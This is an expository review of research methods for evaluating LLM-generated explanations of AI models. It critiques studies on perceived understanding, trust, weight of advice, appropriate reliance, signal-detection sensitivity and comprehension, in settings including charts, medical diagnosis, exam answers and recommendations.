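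The study by Truss and colleagues had no placebo condition, and the time participants spent on each page suggests it needed one. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long, which takes around 50 seconds to read at a typical 240 words a minute. Half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. They can't have read all of it, but this scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding. Perhaps skimming was enough, because the text has clear headings and the most useful fact is that yellow marks the suspicious area. Or participants may have felt they understood more simply because an explanation was there. In the GPT-4o run, the texts nearly doubled the median time per page, from 21 to 41 seconds, so those participants probably read more of them.

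### Length, polish and added facts

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied length by having three LLMs explain their answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for a long explanation, 34 for a short one and 9 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The 179 participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

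Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a person who had read the long explanations would be more confident in the correct one about 54% of the time, compared with 57% after reading the bare statements and 50% by chance. So if an LLM's text is three times as long as the alternative, a higher trust rating may be weak evidence of its quality.

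*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) also found that longer explanations of recommendations tended to get higher human ratings (correlation 0.46). This is weaker evidence about the effect of length itself, since longer texts may also contain more useful content. Researchers can control for length by asking for a fixed number of words or by padding the baseline with placebo text until the lengths match.

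In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, the LLM edited an existing abstract without access to the full paper, so the higher ratings probably came from better wording and structure. Researchers who want to compare what human and LLM explanations include could have the same LLM edit both texts.

Added facts are harder to control because the prompt may lead the model to include them. Truss and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements from the source studies, so the circuit-board text reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' defect detection from 82% to 93%. Readers could not have learned this from the chart, and it would probably raise their trust even if it appeared under the chart without an explanation.

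The researchers checked whether performance figures in the texts explained the gains. Three of the seven texts contained such figures, two favourable and one unfavourable. Without the two favourable scenarios, the gains fell from 0.35 to 0.31 for understanding and from 0.26 to 0.21 for trust. Without all three, they were 0.33 and 0.22. The figures therefore explain at most a small part of the result. However, the researchers also prompted the LLM to present the chart as a decision-support tool and to end with how it helps real users. All seven texts share that favourable framing, so dropping some of them can't remove it. Giving both conditions the same background facts would be a cleaner solution.

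### Assigning people and ordering the conditions

In a between-participant design, researchers randomly assign each person to one condition. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Participants can't compare the explanations because each person sees only one condition. However, some people rate everything higher than others do, which makes small differences between conditions hard to detect. In a within-participant design, each person sees every condition, so researchers can compare the same person's answers across conditions. This removes much of the noise from differences between people but allows carryover, where what people saw earlier affects their later answers. They may have learned to read a chart, or they may rate it more harshly after seeing something better.

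Researchers usually address carryover by varying the order of the conditions. Truss and colleagues had 64 people see all seven charts alone and then all seven with texts, while the other 64 did the reverse. With three conditions, as in the study of abstracts, researchers can use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears equally often in each position. Varying the order spreads carryover across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

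A stricter check is to use only the first half of the session, when each person has seen just one condition. Truss and colleagues report those averages. Because the two orders had equal numbers of people, the averages for the second half follow from the overall ones:

| | First half | Second half (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, chart alone | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understanding, chart and text | 3.91 | 4.01 |
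| **Gain in understanding** | **0.35** | **0.35** |
| Trust, chart alone | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| Trust, chart and text | 3.92 | 4.10 |
| **Gain in trust** | **0.09** | **0.41** |

The gain in understanding is the same in both halves of the study, and in the first half it is significant (p = 0.004). Ratings of understanding were also about 0.10 higher in the second half in both conditions, probably from practice. This rise accounts for a result that Truss and colleagues attribute to learning. People who saw the charts alone first gained 0.46 points from the texts, while people who saw the texts first gained 0.25. The rise adds about 0.10 to the first group's gain and subtracts the same amount from the second group's.

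The gain in trust is much less certain. In the first half it was 0.09 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.40), so most of the overall gain comes from the second half. People may have trusted a chart alone less once they had seen one with a text. It is also possible that the people who saw the charts alone first were more trusting by chance, which would shrink the gain in the first half and increase it in the second. Truss and colleagues reply that the first-half test is imprecise because it uses half the data. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.32, which includes their main estimate of 0.26. They accept that their evidence on trust depends on people having seen both versions.

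Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the XAI Gap*, ran both designs on the same 56 people. The explanations were for a model that used fitness-tracker data to classify people's well-being as positive or negative. First, 25 participants rated a LIME chart and 31 rated a text by LLaMA3 8B, another small open model. On a scale from −3 to 3 for practical qualities such as clarity and efficiency, the chart averaged 0.17 and the text 0.46, but the difference was not significant. After everyone had seen both, the chart's average fell to −0.16 and the text's rose to 1.00, making the gap four times as large.

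Their baseline and outcomes differ from those of Truss and colleagues. The text replaced the chart instead of accompanying it, and people rated how pleasant and easy the explanation was to use, not whether they understood or trusted the model. The LLM also estimated each feature's importance itself, using a few LIME explanations as examples. Its ranking was usually close to LIME's, but the text and the chart could still differ in content as well as format.

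Someone who uses a dashboard at work normally sees one version of it, so a between-participant design is closer to their experience. A side-by-side comparison suits a company that is choosing between two versions. Steyvers and colleagues compromised by showing each person several explanation styles but never the same question twice, and they balanced the styles across people. If Truss and colleagues had done this, each participant would have seen some charts with texts and others without, without rating any chart twice.

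### Hiding the source, checking attention and registering the analysis

People may rate a text differently if they are told an AI wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), participants preferred texts labelled "Human Generated" even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people trusted LLM-written health information more than information from professionals, but an AI label lowered their trust. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), AI labels made no reliable difference to how people rated two short stories, although the study wasn't designed to detect small effects.

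Researchers can remove the labels or give every text the same one, but readers will still guess who wrote each text. Akpinar and colleagues found that readers couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved an LLM, yet their guesses influenced their ratings. It is therefore worth asking participants at the end who they think wrote each text. In the study by Truss and colleagues, the sample text appears under the heading "AI-generated explanation". If participants saw that heading, it probably lowered their ratings, so it wouldn't explain the gains.

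Attention checks are simple questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Only 75 of the 128 participants in this study passed all three, but 41 people missed the same question, whether 2010 came after 1990, and 27 of them passed the other two. Truss and colleagues suspect a fault in the question or its answer key. Among the 75 who passed every check, the gains were slightly larger, at 0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust. Inattention therefore doesn't seem to have produced the result, though someone could pass the checks without reading a 200-word text.

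Researchers can also register their analysis by filing a dated plan before they see the results. Otherwise they could run the analysis with 128 people or 75, and with one or both halves of the session, then report whichever result looked best. Truss and colleagues registered a plan to keep all 128 people in the main analysis and to report the first half of the session separately, which committed them to publishing the weak result for trust.

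### The mixed-effects model

Truss and colleagues had 1,782 complete pairs of ratings, but these came from only 128 people. Treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence, because someone who rates one chart highly tends to rate the others highly too. A mixed-effects model deals with this by combining fixed effects, which are the same for everyone, with random effects, which vary from person to person. The researchers fitted this model once for understanding and once for trust:

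$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Explanation}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{Block}_{ij} + \beta_3\,\text{Sequence}_i + \sum_{k=1}^{6}\gamma_k\,\text{Scenario}_{kj} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $Y_{ij}$ is rating number $j$ from participant $i$.
- $\beta_0$ is the starting point, the expected rating when all the other terms are zero.
- $\beta_1$ is the effect of adding the text. Explanation is 1 if the participant saw a text and 0 if not. This is the number the study set out to estimate, 0.35 for understanding and 0.26 for trust.
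- $\beta_2$ is the difference between the second half of the session and the first, such as the practice effect of about 0.10.
- $\beta_3$ is the overall difference between the people who got one order and the people who got the other.
- Each $\gamma_k$ is the difference between one scenario and bike rental, the reference scenario. The factory-quality chart, for example, got lower ratings for understanding than the bike-rental charts.
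- $u_i$ is participant $i$'s general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model assumes that these tendencies follow a bell curve centred on zero.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains unexplained in that one rating.

The effect of the text varied a lot between participants, although the model assumes it is the same for everyone. Perceived understanding rose for 55.5% of participants, stayed the same for 18.8% and fell for 25.8%. The median change was 0.14 points, equivalent to raising one of the seven ratings by one point. When the researchers let the effect differ between people, the averages barely changed but the confidence intervals became about 60% wider. They still exclude zero, at 0.22 to 0.48 for understanding and 0.14 to 0.37 for trust.

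The scenarios enter the model as fixed effects, so these intervals apply to the seven charts in the study. They don't include uncertainty about how people would respond to other charts.

### Does understanding explain the gain in trust?

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Truss and colleagues proposed that the texts raised perceived understanding, which in turn raised trust. They averaged each person's ratings with and without the texts, took the differences and calculated four numbers:

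- $a = 0.351$, the average rise in understanding.
- $c = 0.255$, the average rise in trust.
- $b = 0.682$, the extra rise in trust that went with each extra point of understanding.
- $c' = 0.016$, the rise in trust that the analysis predicts for someone whose understanding didn't change.

The total effect then splits into an indirect part, through understanding, and a direct part:

$$c = a \times b + c' = 0.239 + 0.016 = 0.255$$

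To measure the uncertainty, the researchers resampled their participants with replacement 10,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. The 95% interval for the indirect effect ran from 0.12 to 0.38, and the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers manipulated only the texts, so the study does not establish that the texts raised trust by raising understanding. People rated understanding and trust together, and liking a text could alone have raised both ratings. People may also feel that they understand a model because they trust it. In a rough calculation from the published figures with the two outcomes swapped, trust appears to account for about 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in understanding, so the data fit both directions of causation fairly well.

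Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't establish a cause. They add that their findings fit either possibility, that the texts produced real understanding or only an illusion of it. Researchers could learn more by changing understanding independently, for instance by training some participants to read the charts, or by measuring it with questions that have correct answers.

### Who gained most

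People who said they rarely used XAI tools gained more from the texts. With each step up the scale from "never" to "very frequently", the gain shrank by about 0.16 points for understanding and 0.13 for trust, possibly because experienced users can already read the charts. Gains in understanding were also largest in the two scenarios where the chart alone was rated lowest, factory quality and circuit boards.

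The limits of the rating scale could produce the same pattern. Frequent users of XAI tools gave higher ratings overall, and someone who already rates their understanding at 5 can't go higher. The measure of experience is also doubtful, since 59% of participants said they used XAI tools at least weekly, a surprisingly large share for a general online sample. Some of them may have been thinking of chatbots. A separate question about everyday AI use gave the opposite result, with frequent users gaining more trust from the texts. These comparisons were exploratory, and only a new study that first measures people's skill at reading charts could show whether beginners benefit more.

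## Measuring acceptance

Researchers use "acceptance" for several different outcomes: the user finds the explanation reasonable, plans to keep using the tool, agrees with the model's prediction, or changes a decision after reading the explanation. One doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a loan officer might read an LLM's explanation of why the bank's model rates an applicant as a high risk, agree with the rating, and still approve the loan because the bank allows some risky lending.

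### Four meanings of acceptance

| Meaning | What researchers ask or observe | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the explanation | "Is this explanation convincing?" | Average rating, or share who agree |
| Intending to use the system | "How likely are you to use this?" | Average rating, or share who agree |
| Agreeing with the output | "Do you think the AI's answer is correct?" | Share of outputs accepted |
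| Changing a decision | People decide, see the output and explanation, then decide again | Switch fraction or weight of advice |

The likelihood-of-use question in the surveys by Martens and colleagues belongs in the second row. The trust ratings in the study by Truss and colleagues are harder to place, because someone who says they trust a prediction may agree with it or may only think that the model is generally reliable.

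Asking people only how much they trust advice can miss how much it influences their decisions. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), physicians made rapid decisions about intensive care before and after seeing a computer model's advice. Their median trust in the models was 4 out of 10, but on average their ratings moved 34% of the way towards the advice.

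### Weight of advice

When a decision is a choice between options, researchers can count how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction. When the decision is a number, they can use the weight of advice, which is where the 34% comes from:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

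Suppose the loan officer first puts the applicant's risk at 40%. The model's estimate is 70%, and after reading the LLM's explanation, the officer settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5, so the officer moved halfway to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the officer had instead lowered their estimate to 34%, the weight would be −0.2.

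Studies treat unusual values differently. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, keeps negative values and limits the measure to between −1 and 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances, so an officer who moved from 40% to 34% would get the same score as one who moved to 46%. It also gives a score of 1 to anyone who overshoots the advice. Both formulas are undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice.

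An average can hide how much people's use of advice varies. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners ignored the algorithm completely in 29% of responses, yet their average weight of advice was 0.54, meaning that on average they moved just over halfway from their own estimate to the algorithm's. In many of the other responses, they must therefore have moved most of the way.

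*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used the measure to compare explanations. Its 63 surgeons and physicians, all of whom had prescribed blood products before surgery, made decisions before and after seeing a decision-support system's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP explanation, or with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Average weight of advice varied by seniority:

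| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences between explanations were significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows (p = 0.135). These separate tests don't establish that fellows respond differently from the other two groups. Fellows already gave the most weight of any group to a result shown without an explanation, so an explanation had less room to increase that weight.

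A higher weight of advice isn't necessarily an improvement, because the formula doesn't include whether the advice was right. The measure rises just as much when an explanation leads doctors to accept wrong advice as when it leads them to correct a mistake.

### Accepting correct advice and resisting incorrect advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring it with two rates, each limited to cases where the advice could change the result:

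- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, calculated them for 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, along with sources it had retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They marked whether each source supported the system's answer and then gave a final answer.

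Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted incorrect advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Both rates depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the system's answer:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
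| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who thought a source supported the system's answer were more willing to follow that answer, whether it was right or wrong. This doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds, because Chanda and colleagues relied on the physicians' own ratings of support and didn't vary support at random. A physician who already leaned towards the system's answer may have read its sources more generously. The second row also includes only 48 decisions. The pattern is still worrying, because a careful doctor would check the sources.

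Sources can also help people catch errors. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues that used general-knowledge questions, also found that sources and inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers, whereas explanations had increased it. Sources may make people more careful overall but still mislead them when a source appears to support a wrong answer.

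### Sensitivity and criterion

Many studies have no initial decision. Participants see an output with its explanation and say whether they think the output is correct. This gives two rates:

- The hit rate $H$ is the share of correct outputs that people accept.
- The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of incorrect outputs that people accept.

An explanation can raise $H$ by helping people recognise correct outputs or by making them more willing to accept any output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two effects.

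The theory assumes that each output seems right to a person to some degree. For correct outputs, these impressions follow one bell curve, and for incorrect outputs they follow another of the same width, usually centred lower. The person accepts every output that seems right enough to pass a certain threshold. The distance between the two curves is the sensitivity $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), and the position of the threshold is the criterion $c$:

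$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, because half of the curve lies below its centre, and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. If people accept correct and incorrect outputs equally often, $d'$ is zero, which means they can't tell the two apart. The value of $c$ is negative when people lean towards accepting outputs and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

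Suppose that without an explanation people accept 50% of correct outputs and 31% of incorrect ones. Then $d'$ is about 0.5 and $c$ is about 0.25. With an explanation, they accept 69% and 50%, so $d'$ is still about 0.5 but $c$ has fallen to about −0.25. The explanation has made them more willing to accept outputs but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

### Judging answers to exam problems

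Palod and colleagues published both rates for five ways of presenting an AI's answer. Their participants were high-school graduates, whom they expected to follow an explanation but not to solve the engineering-exam problems. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for every correct judgement. The five conditions were:

- **Answer alone:** the problem and R1's answer.
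- **Reasoning trace:** the answer and the raw text that R1 generated before giving it.
- **Reasoning summary:** the answer and a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** the answer and a text by another model, DeepSeek V3, arguing that it was correct.
- **Arguments on both sides:** the answer and a text by DeepSeek V3 with reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

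The table shows the published acceptance rates, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from them.

| Condition | Accepted correct answers ($H$) | Accepted incorrect answers ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
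| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Their sensitivity was about the same with the reasoning trace (0.57) as with arguments on both sides (0.54), so the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only arguments on both sides improved this ability. The trace differed mainly in its criterion, since people who read it were more willing to accept answers in general.

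Arguments on both sides and the reasoning summary each led people to accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones than the answer alone did, although the paper says only arguments on both sides had this effect. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of incorrect answers almost unchanged, which contradicts the paper's description of it as persuasive regardless of correctness. The one-sided explanation fits that description better, since it raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of incorrect answers by about 4.

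Arguments on both sides may still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because they led to the lowest acceptance of incorrect answers. Palod and colleagues report a score that penalises accepted errors more heavily, and arguments on both sides scored higher than the trace (0.606 versus 0.589).

All of these differences could be due to chance. The main text of the paper has no significance tests. In a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent, $d'$ is 0.38 higher with arguments on both sides than with the answer alone (95% confidence interval about −0.13 to 0.89), and 0.42 higher with the trace than with the answer alone (about −0.09 to 0.93). The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements. The study is too small to rank the explanations, or even to show that any of them helped.

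### "False trust"

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were incorrect. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. Their own figures go the other way:

| Condition | False trust |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% |
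| Arguments on both sides | 40.9% |

The answer alone did worst. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that people with little subject knowledge couldn't judge an answer without an explanation. That reading is sensible, but it means that any effect the explanations had was to reduce false trust.

Part of the confusion may come from the choice of measure. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, while the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The one-sided explanation raised the false-alarm rate from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised the hit rate (the share of correct answers that people accepted) by more, so false trust fell.

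False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, then

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{(1-a)F}{aH + (1-a)F}$$

Half of the answers in this study were correct. If 90% had been correct and people had accepted correct and incorrect answers at the rates observed in the study, false trust would have been 9.1% for the answer alone and 7.1% for arguments on both sides. A company could therefore report much lower false trust by testing its explanations on easier problems. The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ don't contain $a$, the share of answers that are correct, although people may change their criterion once they notice how reliable a system is.

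### Which explanations people found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments on both sides, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

This is almost the reverse of what the question should have measured. The trace was the only one of the four texts that R1 produced while working out its answer. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards, without seeing R1's reasoning, and was told to explain why the answer was correct. Traces may not be faithful either, but people seem to have rated how clear or plausible a text was rather than how much it revealed about R1.

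Participants also accepted answers more often when they called the trace helpful (86.7%) than when they called it unhelpful (35.6%), but their judgments were correct less often (55.8% versus 66.7%). Palod and colleagues suggest that a convincing trace makes people worse at spotting errors. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

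The best explanation may also depend on what the reader knows. When people thought they might solve a problem with more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides, 61.7% with the trace and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they said they couldn't solve it, they did slightly better with the trace (58.9%) than with arguments on both sides (56.7%), and worst with the answer alone (46.7%). But when they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation (80.0%). Dividing groups of 25 people like this leaves little data in each part, so these results are only ideas to test in a larger study.

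The experiment on length by Steyvers and colleagues shows a similar split, with longer explanations raising people's confidence but not their sensitivity. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, their results correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.14 after long explanations and 0.25 after bare statements, both of which are low.

### Laypeople and clinicians

Readers who know the subject can check an explanation against their own knowledge, so they should be harder to mislead. Orson Xu and colleagues tested this in a *Nature Medicine* study with nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin diseases with an AI tool. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, persuasive LLM explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI's diagnosis, whether or not it was accurate. The effect was much weaker, but still present,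 among people with clinical training.

MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that laypeople's diagnoses became more accurate with AI assistance, largely because they deferred to the AI. Laypeople also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, so a study that measured only how convincing explanations were would have favoured the less informative ones. Clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

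Explanations can also help clinicians. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which radiologists diagnosed patients from written cases and images with help from an LLM. Step-by-step reasoning improved their diagnoses by 7.2% compared with the LLM's diagnosis alone (p = 0.040), and by 9.7% compared with a list of competing diagnoses (p = 0.004). The researchers argue that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors. The two studies used different tasks and explanations, so clinicians may benefit from reasoning they can check but not from a fluent justification of a diagnosis they can already judge by eye.

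HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in Xu's study relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. This is a problem for the weight of advice and Schemmer's two rates, which all require an initial decision made before seeing the AI's output. Asking for that decision may make people rely on the AI less than they would at work, where they often see its output first.

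### Accepting a recommendation

A film recommendation has no correct answer that researchers can look up. The recommendation is good if the person enjoys the film, but most studies measure only whether people intend to watch it.

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, asked Americans which of ten popular films they had seen, then used GPT-4 Turbo to recommend others. One group saw no explanation, another saw a generic explanation that discussed only the recommended film, and a third saw a contextualised explanation that linked the recommended film to films the person had watched. Participants rated each recommendation on seven-point scales.

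The average intention to watch was 4.85 with a contextualised explanation, 4.61 with none and 4.36 with a generic one, so a generic explanation from an LLM could make a recommendation less appealing. However, the test behind this finding treated 2,716 ratings from 759 people as independent, which weakens the evidence. In the study's mixed-effects model, the drop for generic explanations was 0.23 points and not significant (p is about 0.07), while the gain of 0.28 points for contextualised explanations remained significant.

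The same check weakens another finding. Feng and colleagues state in the abstract of the published version that contextualised explanations better met people's affective needs, which they measured with questions about persuasiveness and satisfaction. In the mixed-effects model, contextualised explanations scored 0.17 points higher than no explanation on this measure, and the difference was not significant. They scored 0.42 points higher on transparency, trust and the ability to give feedback, which was clearly significant.

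Interviews with 30 of the participants show why it helps to measure endorsement and intention separately. A 32-year-old man said the recommended films didn't interest him, but felt he had understood that they weren't for him. The explanation had worked for him, even though it reduced his intention to watch. Feng and colleagues had asked people to rate only the explanations, but the interviews revealed that many judged the explanations and the films together.

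The analysis included 759 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey and excluded those who failed attention checks, answered too fast or admitted that they had answered at random. Some of these checks came after people had seen the recommendations, so the explanations could have affected who stayed in the sample.

This risk is easier to see in a larger experiment. *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) recruited 1,900 people to evaluate a restaurant recommendation and kept the 1,363 who had used a site like Yelp and passed the attention checks. Of roughly 380 people per condition, 324 remained in the group with no explanation but only 233 in the group that read a narrated SHAP attribution. The people who remained had similar demographics across groups, but they may have differed in patience or attention.

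GPT-4o wrote the explanations, which were all 60 to 68 words long. One pointed to similar restaurants, one to the tastes of friends and one to the features with the highest SHAP values. The last used the restaurants and features that had most influenced the researchers' own recommendation model, MG-GAT. Participants answered on behalf of their closest friend, which was meant to reduce the temptation to give answers that made them look good. Leng and colleagues give the averages, out of 7, in their supplement:

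| Statement | No explanation | Similar restaurants | Friends' tastes | SHAP | MG-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant matched my friend's interests | 4.77 | 5.47 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 5.82 |
| My friend would click on it | 4.45 | 5.14 | 5.21 | 4.85 | 5.50 |
| The explanation shows what the recommendation is based on | – | 4.89 | 5.03 | 5.64 | 5.83 |
| The explanation persuades my friend to visit | – | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.55 | 5.23 |

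The SHAP text scored well above the first two explanations for showing the basis of the recommendation, but it scored below them on clicking and came last on persuasion. It would have come a close second if acceptance were measured only by endorsement of the explanation.

The MG-GAT explanation scored highest on every statement, but the scenario may have favoured it. In the example that Leng and colleagues print in full, participants first read that their friend had liked two restaurants with chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, suitable for lunch or dinner. The MG-GAT explanation then mentioned all of these features, while the SHAP explanation mentioned free WiFi, parking, options for children and a lively bar. Participants knew little else about their friend's tastes, so it isn't surprising that they found the MG-GAT explanation a better match. The MG-GAT text also ended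 by urging the reader to try the restaurant.

An LLM can make a recommendation sound personal even when it isn't. *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) included a recommender that ranks songs or films only by popularity. A template explanation that the item was popular scored 1.93 out of 5 for music and 2.34 for films, averaged over persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. Explanations written by LLMs that were given the user's history scored between 4.03 and 4.18, close to the scores for recommenders that did use the person's taste.

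For music, even the transparency score rose, from 1.01 for the honest template to between 3.40 and 3.71 for LLM texts that drew on the user's history. The template should have scored higher, because the user's history had played no part in the recommendation. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the explanations and scored them, and no people took part. When scoring, it was given the user's profile, the item and the explanation, so it could check whether the text fitted the user but not whether it gave the real reason for the recommendation. A person using a music app usually couldn't check the reason either.

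## Measuring comprehension

Researchers need questions with correct answers to find out what readers have understood, because people can accept a loan decision without understanding it or appeal one they fully understand. Such questions can test whether people understand the explanation's text, what the text leaves open, or the model it explains.

Take the applicant whose 48-month loan the bank refused. The LLM's letter named the loan's length as the main factor against them.

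| What the question tests | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text | According to the letter, which factor counted most against the applicant? | The length of the loan |
| What the text leaves open | Does the letter establish that the model would have approved a 24-month loan? | No |
| The model | If the applicant asked for 24 months instead, would the model approve the loan? | Whatever the model outputs for that application |

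Two of these questions concern the same 24-month loan, but a reader could get one right and the other wrong. The SHAP value behind the letter measures how much the loan's actual length moved the prediction, and it may not be enough to work out the effect of a different length. Someone who thinks the letter promises approval at 24 months has misread it, even if the model would approve the shorter loan. A single "comprehension" score can hide the difference between understanding the text and understanding the model. The credit quiz by Martens and colleagues, for example, included questions about both.

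### Perceived understanding and the illusion of explanatory depth

Asking people whether they understood is much quicker. The 0.35-point gain that Truss and colleagues found is in this kind of perceived understanding. But people tend to overrate how well they understand how things work, a bias that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

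1. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale.
2. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

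*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists several likely reasons people overestimate how well they understand a system. Those who can name its parts often assume they know how the parts work together. People also get little practice at explaining complicated things and have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain. A SHAP explanation could easily encourage the first mistake, because it gives every feature a number but doesn't show how features interact.

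Chromik and colleagues asked 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers to play private lenders. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and with the applicant's details shaded according to their SHAP values. They rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers tested them on it. A hard test might shake the confidence of people who understood the model quite well, so the fall alone doesn't prove that their first rating was too high. Researchers also need to compare the ratings with the test scores.

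The way an explanation reaches the reader may matter too. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a poster by Aslanov (2025), 102 university students predicted how well they could explain four things, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first got texts by asking a customised version of ChatGPT, one read the same texts directly, and one had no texts. ChatGPT-4.5 had written the texts in advance, so the first two groups differed only in how they got them. The chatbot group had the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating, and its explanations were less accurate than those of the students who had read the texts directly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests one reason, that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

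Wording can also inflate ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio operates. Similarly, a participant who agrees that they understand how a credit model works may only mean that they can read its output. A more specific item, such as "I could explain how the model combines loan length and account balance", would be less ambiguous.

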